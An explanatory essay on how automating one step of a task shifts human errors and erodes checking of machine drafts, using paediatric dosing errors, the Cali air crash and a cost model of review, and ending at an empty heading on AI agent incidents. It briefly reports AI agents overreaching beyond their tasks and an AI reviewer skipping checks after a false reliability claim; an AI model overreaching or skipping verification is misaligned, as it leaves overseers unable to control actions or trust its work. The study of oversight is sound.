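# How automating one step of a task changes where human errors occur, and how well people check machine-drafted actions

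## Basic ideas about steps, errors and checking

Automation usually takes over one step of a task, such as a calculation or the first draft of a letter, and leaves people to supply the inputs, check the output and act on it. People can still make mistakes in those steps. People in aviation have long asked whether automating one step leads to more, fewer or different mistakes in the others. It is also a practical question in hospitals, where doctors order drugs through software, and in programming, where AI systems now write code and run commands that a person may only glance at.

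### One task in six steps

Giving medicine to a child is a useful example, because the right dose depends on the child's weight and someone has to work it out each time. The work runs roughly like this:

1. Gather the child's weight and history.
2. Choose the drug.
3. Calculate the dose, usually as an amount per kilogram.
4. Enter the order, on paper or in software.
5. Check the order.
6. Give the drug.

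A workflow is a sequence like this, together with the people, equipment and information it needs. Hospital researchers often divide the same process into four stages, which *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* gives as prescribing, dispensing, administration, and monitoring the patient afterwards. Prescribing covers the first four steps of the earlier list.

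Different errors can occur at each step. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* notes that staff have to keep verifying the weight on file because children grow. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* adds wrongly recorded weights, arithmetic mistakes and a misplaced decimal point, which can multiply a dose by ten.

In March 2020 a child in an English hospital received ten times the intended dose of dalteparin, a drug against blood clots, although the doctor had calculated the dose correctly. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated accidents in English healthcare, traced how this happened. The girl weighed 15.2 kg and needed 100 units per kilogram, so the doctor worked out 1,520 units by hand and rounded to 1,500. The doctor then picked the drug from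 a menu meant for adults, and the software filled the dose box with 15,000. The doctor meant to change the figure but didn't. A pharmacist saw the "15" but didn't register the extra zero. Several nurses thought the dose was high but gave it because pharmacy had approved it and the doctor had typed a comment about a discussion with the blood specialists. The girl had received five doses by the time another nurse, puzzled by an unfamiliar box, looked up the dose and recalculated it. A scan showed new bleeding in the girl's brain.

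### What "the errors moved" can mean

Suppose a hospital buys software that does the calculation in step 3. Arithmetic slips disappear, and a year later someone says the errors have just moved to the recording of weights. That remark could describe three different situations.

An error shift occurs when automating one step raises the error rate at another. For example, nurses who used to weigh every child before doing the sum might start copying an old weight from the file once software does the sum for them. The automation would then have caused a larger fraction of the weights to be wrong.

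When only the error mix changes, no step gets worse. Staff record wrong weights just as often as before, but wrong weights make up a larger share of the remaining errors because the arithmetic slips are gone. Patients are better off because there are fewer errors overall.

A new error is one that the old process could not produce. The dalteparin case contains one, since nobody filling in a blank paper chart can leave a computer's adult dose unchanged. The error led to a tenfold overdose, which was already a known hazard of children's medicine. HSIB cites a review that traced most tenfold overdoses to decimal points.

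A hospital should weigh a shift in errors as a drawback of the software, whereas a change in mix is a by-product of the software's success. The two can look identical in a table of percentages. *Clinical Factors Associated With Patterns of Medication Errors Among Pediatric Hospitalized Patients*, which followed 358 children in northwest Ethiopia, counted 254 errors, with 40% in prescribing, 33% in administration, 19% in dispensing and 9% in monitoring. Removing all 102 prescribing errors would raise administration's share from 33% to 55%, even though the number of administration errors would still be 83. Someone who saw only those two percentages might well conclude that the nurses had become careless.

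Comparing the error rate at the step before and after the change distinguishes the two. This rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times someone performed the step. A shift is a rise in this rate that the automation caused, so a rise alone doesn't show that errors shifted. The hospital may have lost staff or admitted sicker children in the same year.

An overall error rate can also hide changes in particular kinds of error. In 2017, Larose and colleagues ran a simulation with trainee doctors in a children's emergency department, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Some trainees had a book of doses already calculated for each weight, and the others had a card listing milligrams per kilogram. The book was associated with a much lower risk of tenfold errors in injected and infused drugs, but not with a lower overall error rate. Other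 mistakes may have replaced the tenfold ones, or tenfold errors may have been too few to change the total. The overall rate is compatible with both explanations, and by itself it would have hidden the drop in some of the most dangerous mistakes.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it more briefly as a tendency to over-rely on automation. The hard part is deciding when reliance is excessive. It is sensible to rely on a calculator that is almost always right, even though people who do so will occasionally be wrong along with it. Their reliance counts as bias only if evidence within reach should have changed their minds.

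PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital mix-up that meets that condition. The handwritten entry on a patient's medication record correctly listed Dilantin, a seizure drug, but the automated drug cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed the mismatch and trusted the screen. By the next morning, the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

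Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less often or less closely because one expects it to be right. A complacent person may therefore never see evidence that the machine is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap, and an observer who sees only the final mistake often can't tell which was involved.

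A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as the nurse did at the drug cabinet. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The dalteparin case shows how staff can become prone to omission errors. Clinicians told HSIB that they expected the software to warn them when a dose did not fit a child's weight, but the hospital appeared to have set up no such alert for dalteparin. Staff who expect a warning will tend to take its absence as reassurance.

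People also miss errors when no machine is involved, so a missed error alone does not show automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing alerts, therefore compared participants whose alerts failed to appear with participants who worked without alerts. Only the extra misses in the first group can be attributed to the automation.

### Advice, drafts and permission

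How much work is left for a person depends on what the machine produces. Decision support is software that offers alerts, calculations or recommendations while a person decides. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, divides it into tools that improve a clinician's own abilities and tools that take over some of the clinician's work. A monitor that plots a patient's pulse is the first kind. When a system proposes a diagnosis, which is the second kind, the clinician's job shifts to monitoring and evaluating its output.

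A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write answers, summaries and letters. An AI agent also takes actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that include one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions there, such as clicking buttons on a web page or running code.

When software only advises, a person still has to make the decision and carry it out. A doctor who reads a suggested dose and then writes the order has at least one occasion to think about the number. A draft is a message, order, note, command or plan that a machine prepares and a person may approve, edit or reject. The person who checks it before it takes effect is the reviewer. Thinking about the content becomes optional, because the reviewer can approve a draft with one click without reading it. To check it properly,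 the reviewer has to look for what is wrong or missing in something that already looks finished.

An agent that acts with permission narrows the reviewer's view again. It shows a permission prompt, which asks for approval before one particular action, such as deleting a file. The reviewer has to judge that action in the middle of a long job and may see little of what led up to it. Developers can reduce this problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent platform offers plain confirmation for simple cases and, for others, a mode that hands control back to the person, who can change the details before anything runs.

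Feng and colleagues arrange such choices by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that developers choose the level, and that even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every step. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of the company's coding agent, in which people who have clicked "approve" enough times stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company began replacing the prompts with an automated check of each action as the default for many users.

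### Measuring how well people check

The most direct measure of how well a reviewer checks drafts is the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or blocks. People missed many errors even before machines wrote drafts. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited records at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, of which staff had detected 26%.

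Checks may miss errors partly because of what people check against. HSIB distinguishes checking that the prepared medicine matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription itself is right. Staff who compared the girl's 15,000-unit syringes with the order that weekend would have found a match each time, because the order also specified 15,000 units.

A detection rate needs to be read alongside a false rejection rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would detect 100% of errors. A false rejection is the refusal of a correct draft, or a "correction" that spoils it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives evidence on both from an experiment with agents that sometimes went beyond what the task called for. Depending on the set-up, participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in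 permission prompts. The agents still completed most of the actions that the tasks required, so false rejections do not seem to have been common.

The remaining error rate, the share of all cases still wrong after review, is what matters most to the patient or the owner of the computer. It depends on the quality of the drafts and on the reviewer. If the drafts improve enough, it can fall even if reviewers become less watchful.

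The approval rate, the share of all drafts or requests that reviewers accept, is the easiest of these figures to collect and to misread. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one dangerous request on average.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of them refused it, which is a poor detection rate. However, Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, and the testers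 had no code of their own at risk.

Effort and confidence are also poor measures of how well people check. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how users oversee a coding agent, ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the specific evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

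### Kinds of evidence

Theories of automation explain why errors might move and suggest where to look for them, but they can't show how large the effect is. Case reports follow a single error through every step, often with interviews of the people involved, and are the best source on how a wrong order gets past six or seven careful professionals. They don't show how often such errors happen, and they exist only where somebody noticed the error and wrote it down. Li and colleagues found 11,302 prescribing errors by audit, of which 36 had an incident report, and 2,883 administration errors by direct observation, of which none had one.

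Studies of hospitals before and after new software involve real patients and ordinary working conditions, but staffing, training and error recording may change in the same months. Counts of errors at each step come closest to separating an error shift from a change in mix, provided the researchers also count how often staff performed each step. That takes a lot of work, and few research teams can keep it up for long or across many wards.

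In experiments, researchers can plant mistakes in the drafts, known as seeded errors. Because they know which drafts are wrong, they can calculate the detection rate exactly, but the setting is artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a well-known experiment in which radiologists received suggestions from a simulated AI system that was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. According to the review, the design has strong internal validity, but its figures should not be applied directly to practice. Randomised trials also assign doctors to good or bad advice by chance, which makes it much easier to conclude that the advice caused any difference between the groups. These trials have to use written or simulated cases, because it would be unethical to give wrong advice to a doctor treating a real patient.

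Usage records from deployed AI agents cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people making those decisions are doing their own work and have something to lose. However, click logs normally don't reliably show which approved actions were mistakes.

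## Theories of why errors move and why checking weakens

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, doubted that giving a person's task to a machine would get rid of human error, as engineers in the 1970s often hoped. They describe an automatic navigator that can guide an aircraft along a route once the crew has typed in its starting position. One crew entered a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the device detected the error until after take-off, and they had to turn back because nobody could reset the device in flight. The device had taken over the navigation, and the crew made their error when entering the data it needed.

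The same report credits several devices with making flying safer. An alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground became compulsory in the United States in 1974, and crashes into terrain fell dramatically afterwards, although pilots complained about false alarms. *Reflections on Human Error* (1989) suggests that with automation, people may make fewer errors but more critical ones. If so, the number of errors could fall while the total harm stayed the same or grew.

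### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why automation causes trouble for people. It deals mainly with industrial plants where operators in a control room look after a continuous process. Designers automate the parts of the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they tend to include the hardest ones. Operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

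Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. After years of monitoring automatic controls, an experienced operator becomes more like a novice and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop that feel. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than on an average day.

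People are bad at monitoring machines. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. People who control a process by hand, however, do notice odd values among the variables they are working with. More fundamentally, if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

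On this account, errors should become rarer in normal operation and cluster around the machine's failures, which operators will notice late and handle badly. The argument is persuasive for people who must take over a fast process at short notice. But Bainbridge gave no error counts, and some of her evidence was thin. For example, she relied on a symposium talk for the finding that a computer aid can make performance worse, because operators still make the decision themselves and then have to check the computer too.

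The argument also fits some checking jobs better than others. A pharmacist reviewing a child's dose usually has minutes, not seconds, and can redo the sum on a calculator. The argument fits better when a language model has summarised a long medical record, because the reviewer would have to read the whole record to find what the summary left out.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift. Wiener and Curry had found that many pilots switched off the autopilot for the same reason, though the two researchers knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes occasional hand-flying as one of the lessons aviation has learned.

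Practice is harder to arrange for people who never did the work by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that later operators would lack those skills. Software companies may now be in a similar position. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, and some researchers argue that coding agents erode the skills this oversight requires.

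### Four stages of a task

The effects of automation depend largely on which part of the work the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For instance, a system might gather all the data but leave the whole decision to a person.

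The framework is a guide for designers and does not predict error rates. But combined with the argument about lost practice and weak monitoring, it suggests where to look for errors in the dosing task.

| Stage | What software might do | Errors that should fall | Errors to look for afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Copy the child's weight from the file | Typing slips | Old weights that nobody compares with the child |
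| Analysing | Multiply the weight by the dose per kilogram | Arithmetic slips | Wrong weights that pass through the sum unnoticed |
| Deciding | Recommend a drug and a dose | Overlooked options | Wrong recommendations that the doctor accepts |
| Acting | Send the order or set the pump | Copying mistakes | Wrong orders that take effect before anyone can stop them |

Automating the last stage of a task leaves the least time to correct errors. Wiener and Curry describe a twin-engined airliner with a device that detected a loss of engine power and automatically adjusted that engine's propeller, so that a crew under pressure would not shut down the wrong engine. Shortly after a take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hose in the sensor triggered the device on the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then made the mistake the device was meant to prevent and shut down the left engine, which was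 also healthy. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific, and people died.

### The dosing task in numbers

Suppose staff gather wrong information, such as a patient's old weight, for 4% of doses and miscalculate 6%. If the two mistakes are independent and either one makes the dose wrong, then about 90.2% of doses (0.96 × 0.94) are right and 9.8% are wrong.

A hospital now buys software that cuts calculation errors to 0.5%. The share of correct doses rises to 0.96 × 0.995, which leaves 4.5% wrong. The share of wrong doses that involve a gathering error rises from 41% to 89%. The staff are no worse at gathering, so this increase is purely a change in error mix.

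The gain would vanish only if gathering errors rose from 4% to about 9.3%. Even at 7%, a serious error shift, 7.5% of doses would be wrong, which is still fewer than before. This calculation treats every wrong dose as equally harmful. If the remaining mistakes are more dangerous than the arithmetic slips were, a smaller rise would make patients worse off.

Gathering errors could get through more often even if staff weigh children as carefully as ever. Someone who works out a dose by hand has to look at the weight, and may notice that 42 kg can't be right for a toddler. Suppose staff record 6% of weights wrongly and the person doing the sum catches a third of these, leaving the original 4%. Once software does the sum, all 6% go through, and 6.5% of doses are wrong instead of the 4.5% the hospital expected. This would wipe out the whole gain only if the people doing the sums had been catching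 about 57% of the wrong weights.

### When better drafts leave more errors

Review can be put into numbers just as simply:

remaining error rate = draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those, 3% of cases are still wrong after review. If better software lowers the draft error rate to 4% but reviewers now catch only 10% of the errors, 3.6% of cases are still wrong, so the finished work is worse even though the drafts are better. Reviewers would have to catch at least 25% of the errors in the new drafts to do as well as before. These calculations assume that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts.

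Experiments on rare targets and on advice that is hard to verify give some reason to expect detection to fall even when drafts improve this little, but they do not show that it would fall this much. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable machines are the most dangerous. People who run a very unreliable machine expect faults and become good at handling them, while a very reliable machine rarely has faults to handle. A machine in between can seem dependable enough to trust and still fail fairly often.

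### How much checking is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the errors it would find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking a sensible reviewer would do. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once and gave it up because he lost more time bandaging his throat than he saved. Lijo's complaint is that studies of AI often time the work and leave out the cost of the mistakes. The model of checking makes five assumptions:

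- **A1.** A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- **A2.** If there is an error, every further minute of checking has the same chance of finding it.
- **A3.** A repaired draft is correct.
- **A4.** The reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected minutes, including the later cost of missed errors, given what they believe about how often drafts are wrong.
- **A5.** The reviewer settles on a checking time in advance and reads the whole draft, without stopping at the first problem.

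Let *q* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and an error that slips through costs someone *c* minutes later on. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error is *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*). Another minute finds that error with a chance of roughly 1 in *κ*, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth continuing until the chance of an unfound error has dropped to

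*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

which takes *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. If drafts are wrong less often than *q*† to begin with, checking does not pay at all.

In Lijo's example an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and costs 600 if missed, so *q*† is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for a reviewer who knows the true error rate:

| Drafts that are wrong | Minutes of checking | Detection rate | Remaining error rate |
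|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

This reviewer makes no mistakes of judgement, yet the detection rate falls sharply as the drafts improve. A low detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer was careless. The remaining error rate stays the same until the drafts are good enough to leave unchecked, so until then better drafts only save time.

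Real reviewers have to guess the error rate. If they believe the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are, and still check a little, they let through ten times as many errors. In the example, they save about 12 minutes of working time per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once later losses are counted. If they instead believe the drafts are ten times less reliable than they are, they lose only about 7 minutes. Measuring the true rate also takes a lot of work, because someone has to check 352 drafts and find every one correct to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong.

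The model also helps explain how better drafts could leave more errors if a reviewer slightly underestimates the error rate. Suppose a reviewer's *q*† is 3%. When 5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and leaves 3% of drafts wrong. When the error rate falls to 4%, the reviewer should catch 25% of the errors and again leave 3% of drafts wrong. A reviewer who catches only 10% leaves 3.6% wrong, and is behaving as though the error rate were 3.3% instead of 4%.

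Lijo draws four predictions from the model:

- **P1.** Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. Going from 10% wrong to 1% saves as much checking as going from 1% to 0.1%, as long as checking is still worthwhile.
- **P2.** Among reviewers who know the error rate, better drafts do not reduce the remaining errors until checking stops being worthwhile.
- **P3.** Making drafts easier to check, for example by adding sources or tests, reduces both the remaining errors and the total time. Greater accuracy alone mainly saves time.
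- **P4.** Leading reviewers to trust drafts too much makes the work faster and worse, never faster and better.

For dosing software, P3 would favour showing the child's weight and the date of weighing next to the dose.

The exact formulas depend on how reviewers search. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the remaining error rate rises as the drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. If the chance of finding an error changes during the search, the logarithmic rule in P1 fails. P4 is more robust because it assumes only that people who expect fewer errors have less reason to look for them. Lijo proves that, however the search works, too much trust never makes a reviewer slower or more accurate.

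### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested P1 and P4 on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, taken from reports the companies filed after the model's training data were collected. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the number of lookups measured its effort. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

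When the instructions gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of that rate, as P1 predicts. Individual reviews did not follow this curve, since in 96% of them the model looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the stated rate was 2%, everything in 54% of reviews at 5%, and everything in all reviews at 10% and above. The model apparently calculated the break-even point from its instructions and acted on it. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

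For P4, Lijo used 40 briefs, of which 30% were wrong. When the reviewer model was told the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and let through nine of the twelve wrong briefs. By the time values in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

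The experiment shows that a false statement about reliability can be enough to stop one AI model from checking. It supports the theory behind P4 less strongly, because the model was given the costs and largely calculated its choice from them, whereas human reviewers rarely know the cost of a miss or the error rate. The experiment did not test P3, and it did not really test P2 because wherever the reviewer checked, it checked every figure and missed no errors.

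### Bias or a reasonable saving of effort

People who discuss automation bias regard a missed error as a failure of judgement. In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced a stronger term, "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times explains it as giving up control of one's thinking and adopting the AI's judgement as one's own.

Economists who study rational inattention start instead from the fact that people can take in only limited information and have to ration their attention. Mackowiak, an economist at the European Central Bank, and a co-author built a model of how people prepare for rare events. People are unprepared when an event is improbable, when the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and when each person's best action moves with what others do. A wrong draft in a long run of good ones has at least the first two features.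 The economists also identify conditions under which society would be better off if people thought harder about rare events.

Skipping a check can thus be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for other people. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes of people's time. If the reviewer loses only 60 of those minutes, then by the same formula it isn't worth their time to check any draft that is wrong less than 10% of the time. Training such a reviewer to resist automation bias would probably achieve little, because their judgement is not the problem. Making the check quicker, or making missed errors have greater consequences for the reviewer, should work better.

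An experiment could distinguish bias from sensible effort-saving by telling reviewers the true error rate, varying how serious a miss is and recording what they look at. Someone who is saving effort sensibly should check more when errors become more common or more serious, and should act on contrary evidence once they have seen it. A biased reviewer will discount that evidence even after seeing it. The nurse who saw that the handwritten record and the drug cabinet disagreed, and trusted the cabinet, looks like a case of bias. Saving effort could explain at most why the nurse didn't then ask a colleague. In Lijo's experiment, by contrast, the AI reviewer corrected every planted error whose evidence it had looked up, so all its misses came from not looking.

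Much of the existing evidence can't show whether people check little because they trust a model too much or because a wrong answer matters little to them. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because OpenAI's GPT-4 model handled it badly. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes on average. They may have trusted the model too much. But as Lijo points out, people who judged its reliability correctly would also have checked little if a wrong answer had almost no consequences for them.

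Researchers also lack an agreed standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, and people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. By Lijo's formula, people should check less as reliability increases. The same behaviour could therefore count as complacent by one standard and efficient by the other, unless the experimenters set the penalties for looking and for missing beforehand and tell the participants what they are.

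## Case reports of errors that passed through automated steps

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) teaching hospital swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed UCSF's division of hospital medicine, interviewed staff who had handled the order and made the case the core of his book, *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said the hospital had the best computer system money could buy. The order was wrong, but the software multiplied correctly and the dispensing robot counted the tablets correctly.

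### How one tablet became 38½

A boy with a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections had come in for a routine colonoscopy and was due a dose of the antibiotic Septra that evening. A trainee doctor ordered it as an amount per kilogram of body weight, and a pharmacist asked for a change to 160 mg, which is one tablet. According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the ordering screen kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram. The boy weighed 38.5 kg, so the order came to 38.5 tablets instead of one.

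The doctor thought the number on the screen was the whole dose. On paper, the doctor would have written "160 mg" from scratch, and no earlier unit could have carried over, so this was a new error. But units also go missing from written lists. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient whose list of home medicines gave the heart drug digoxin as 0.0625, with no unit. The dose was already wrong when a doctor at the next facility correctly converted it from milligrams to micrograms. The patient received ten times the intended amount and died.

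The UCSF software flagged the overdose, but each time a warning appeared, someone kept the dose. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) attributes this essentially to everyone trusting the electronic record, which doctors, pharmacists and nurses followed to the letter. Staff were also used to warnings that didn't matter. One doctor told Ophthalmology Business (2017) of seeing a similar alert five to ten times a day, and someone who sees it that often may treat a warning as just another interruption. A paper chart gives no warnings, so staff would have had to notice the dose themselves. In the digoxin case, too, a pharmacist overrode a maximum-dose warning and didn't call the doctor, although hospital policy required the call.

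The order that came back to the pharmacy had a physician's signature. The pharmacist had asked for a correction and probably assumed this was it. *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, reports that the hospital's investigation also found the pharmacy too busy and prone to distraction. A paper order would also have carried a doctor's signature, so the approval might have failed in the same way, but someone would then have had to count out the tablets.

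At UCSF, a robot that the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million packed the 38½ tablets in bar-coded wrappers on half a dozen plastic rings. Technicians only sorted the packages by destination. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot because the machine was so accurate, according to a passage that Nicholas Carr quotes on the blog Rough Type. That accuracy was limited to filling orders as written.

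Carr and Skeptical Scalpel both believe that a person counting out the tablets would probably have questioned the number. That is plausible, but people have also prepared absurdly large doses by hand. PSNet, an American patient safety site, describes a nurse who misread a correct electronic order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The hospital stocked the drug in 250 mg vials, so the overdose required 32 vials instead of four. The nurse gave it, and the patient died within minutes.

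The nurse at the boy's bedside had doubts. She was working on an unfamiliar ward and had only given Septra before as a liquid or through a drip. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the bar code on the first tablet. The scan confirmed a dose of 39 tablets, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had said he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. Hours later, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

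The scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, but the nurse took it as evidence that the order was right. HSIB warned about the same confusion in the dalteparin case. A paper record would also have matched the tablets if someone had copied the wrong order into it. However, Patient Safety Solutions recalls that nurses used to make a "mental approximation" of whether a dose was reasonable, and believes many now leave this to the software. It describes another nurse who was surprised by an order for 100 units of insulin but gave it after the bar code and electronic record agreed. Still uneasy, the nurse then looked up the patient's earlier dose, found it was 10 units, and treated the patient in time to prevent serious harm.

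A wrong input can also pass through much simpler automation. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) discusses a 17-month-old girl whose weight of 25 pounds a nurse had entered as 25 kilograms. The software calculated her antibiotic dose from that figure, and she received four doses of about twice the right size before her mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers. Bokser, the medical director for IT at the same San Francisco children's hospital, suggests that a doctor who had to write down "25 kilograms" might have noticed that it was too heavy for the toddler in the room. The theory of automated calculation predicts the loss of this check, although Bokser is guessing about what the doctor would have done.

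### Two beacons called R

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the flight from the cockpit recordings and the flight computer's memory. The Boeing 757 had left about two hours late. Five minutes before the crash, the controller offered the crew a different runway from the one they had programmed. They accepted, which left them too little time to study the approach.

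The captain had just set the computer to fly direct to Cali. This removed every point along the way from the map display, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the new approach began. The crew flew past Tulua without realising and then struggled to find it.

One of the pilots also entered "R", the letter on the approach chart for Rozo, a beacon near the runway. Colombia had assigned the same letter to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá. The navigation database supplier could not enter R twice, and gave it to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city and airport. Typing R therefore brought up a list with Romeo at the top and without Rozo, which a pilot could find only by typing its full name. The aircraft turned left towards Bogotá, about 130 miles away.

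The mistake was visible on the screen. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the choice. Once they confirmed it, the line became solid magenta and the simulated aircraft turned. American Airlines required pilots to verify such a change and get the other pilot's approval before confirming it. According to the findings, republished by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot did neither.

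After flying east for about a minute, the crew turned right to line up with the runway. They had been descending the whole time, and high ground was now in their way. The ground-proximity alarm, the kind of device that Wiener and Curry credited with reducing such crashes, sounded about 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended.

According to Aeronautica Civil, pilots trusted the magenta line on the display because it was so accurate that airlines could let them navigate mainly by it, and they came to believe that following it kept them safe. But the display showed no terrain and normally left out beacons behind the aircraft. With older methods, the crew would have worked directly from the chart and the radio beacons. The chart marked Rozo as R, so they would not have had to choose from a list that left Rozo out.

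The wrong entry was only part of the cause. Aeronautica Civil lists poor planning, continuing the approach despite obvious confusion, and failing to return to basic radio navigation among the probable causes. It lists the disappearing points and the mismatched names as contributing factors. If the crew had stopped descending when they lost track of their position, they would have had time to correct the entry.

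A similar slip can happen with hospital software. Patient Safety Solutions reports that a pharmacy worker typed "DIL", was interrupted, and on returning ordered diltiazem instead of Dilantin.

### Incidents involving AI agents

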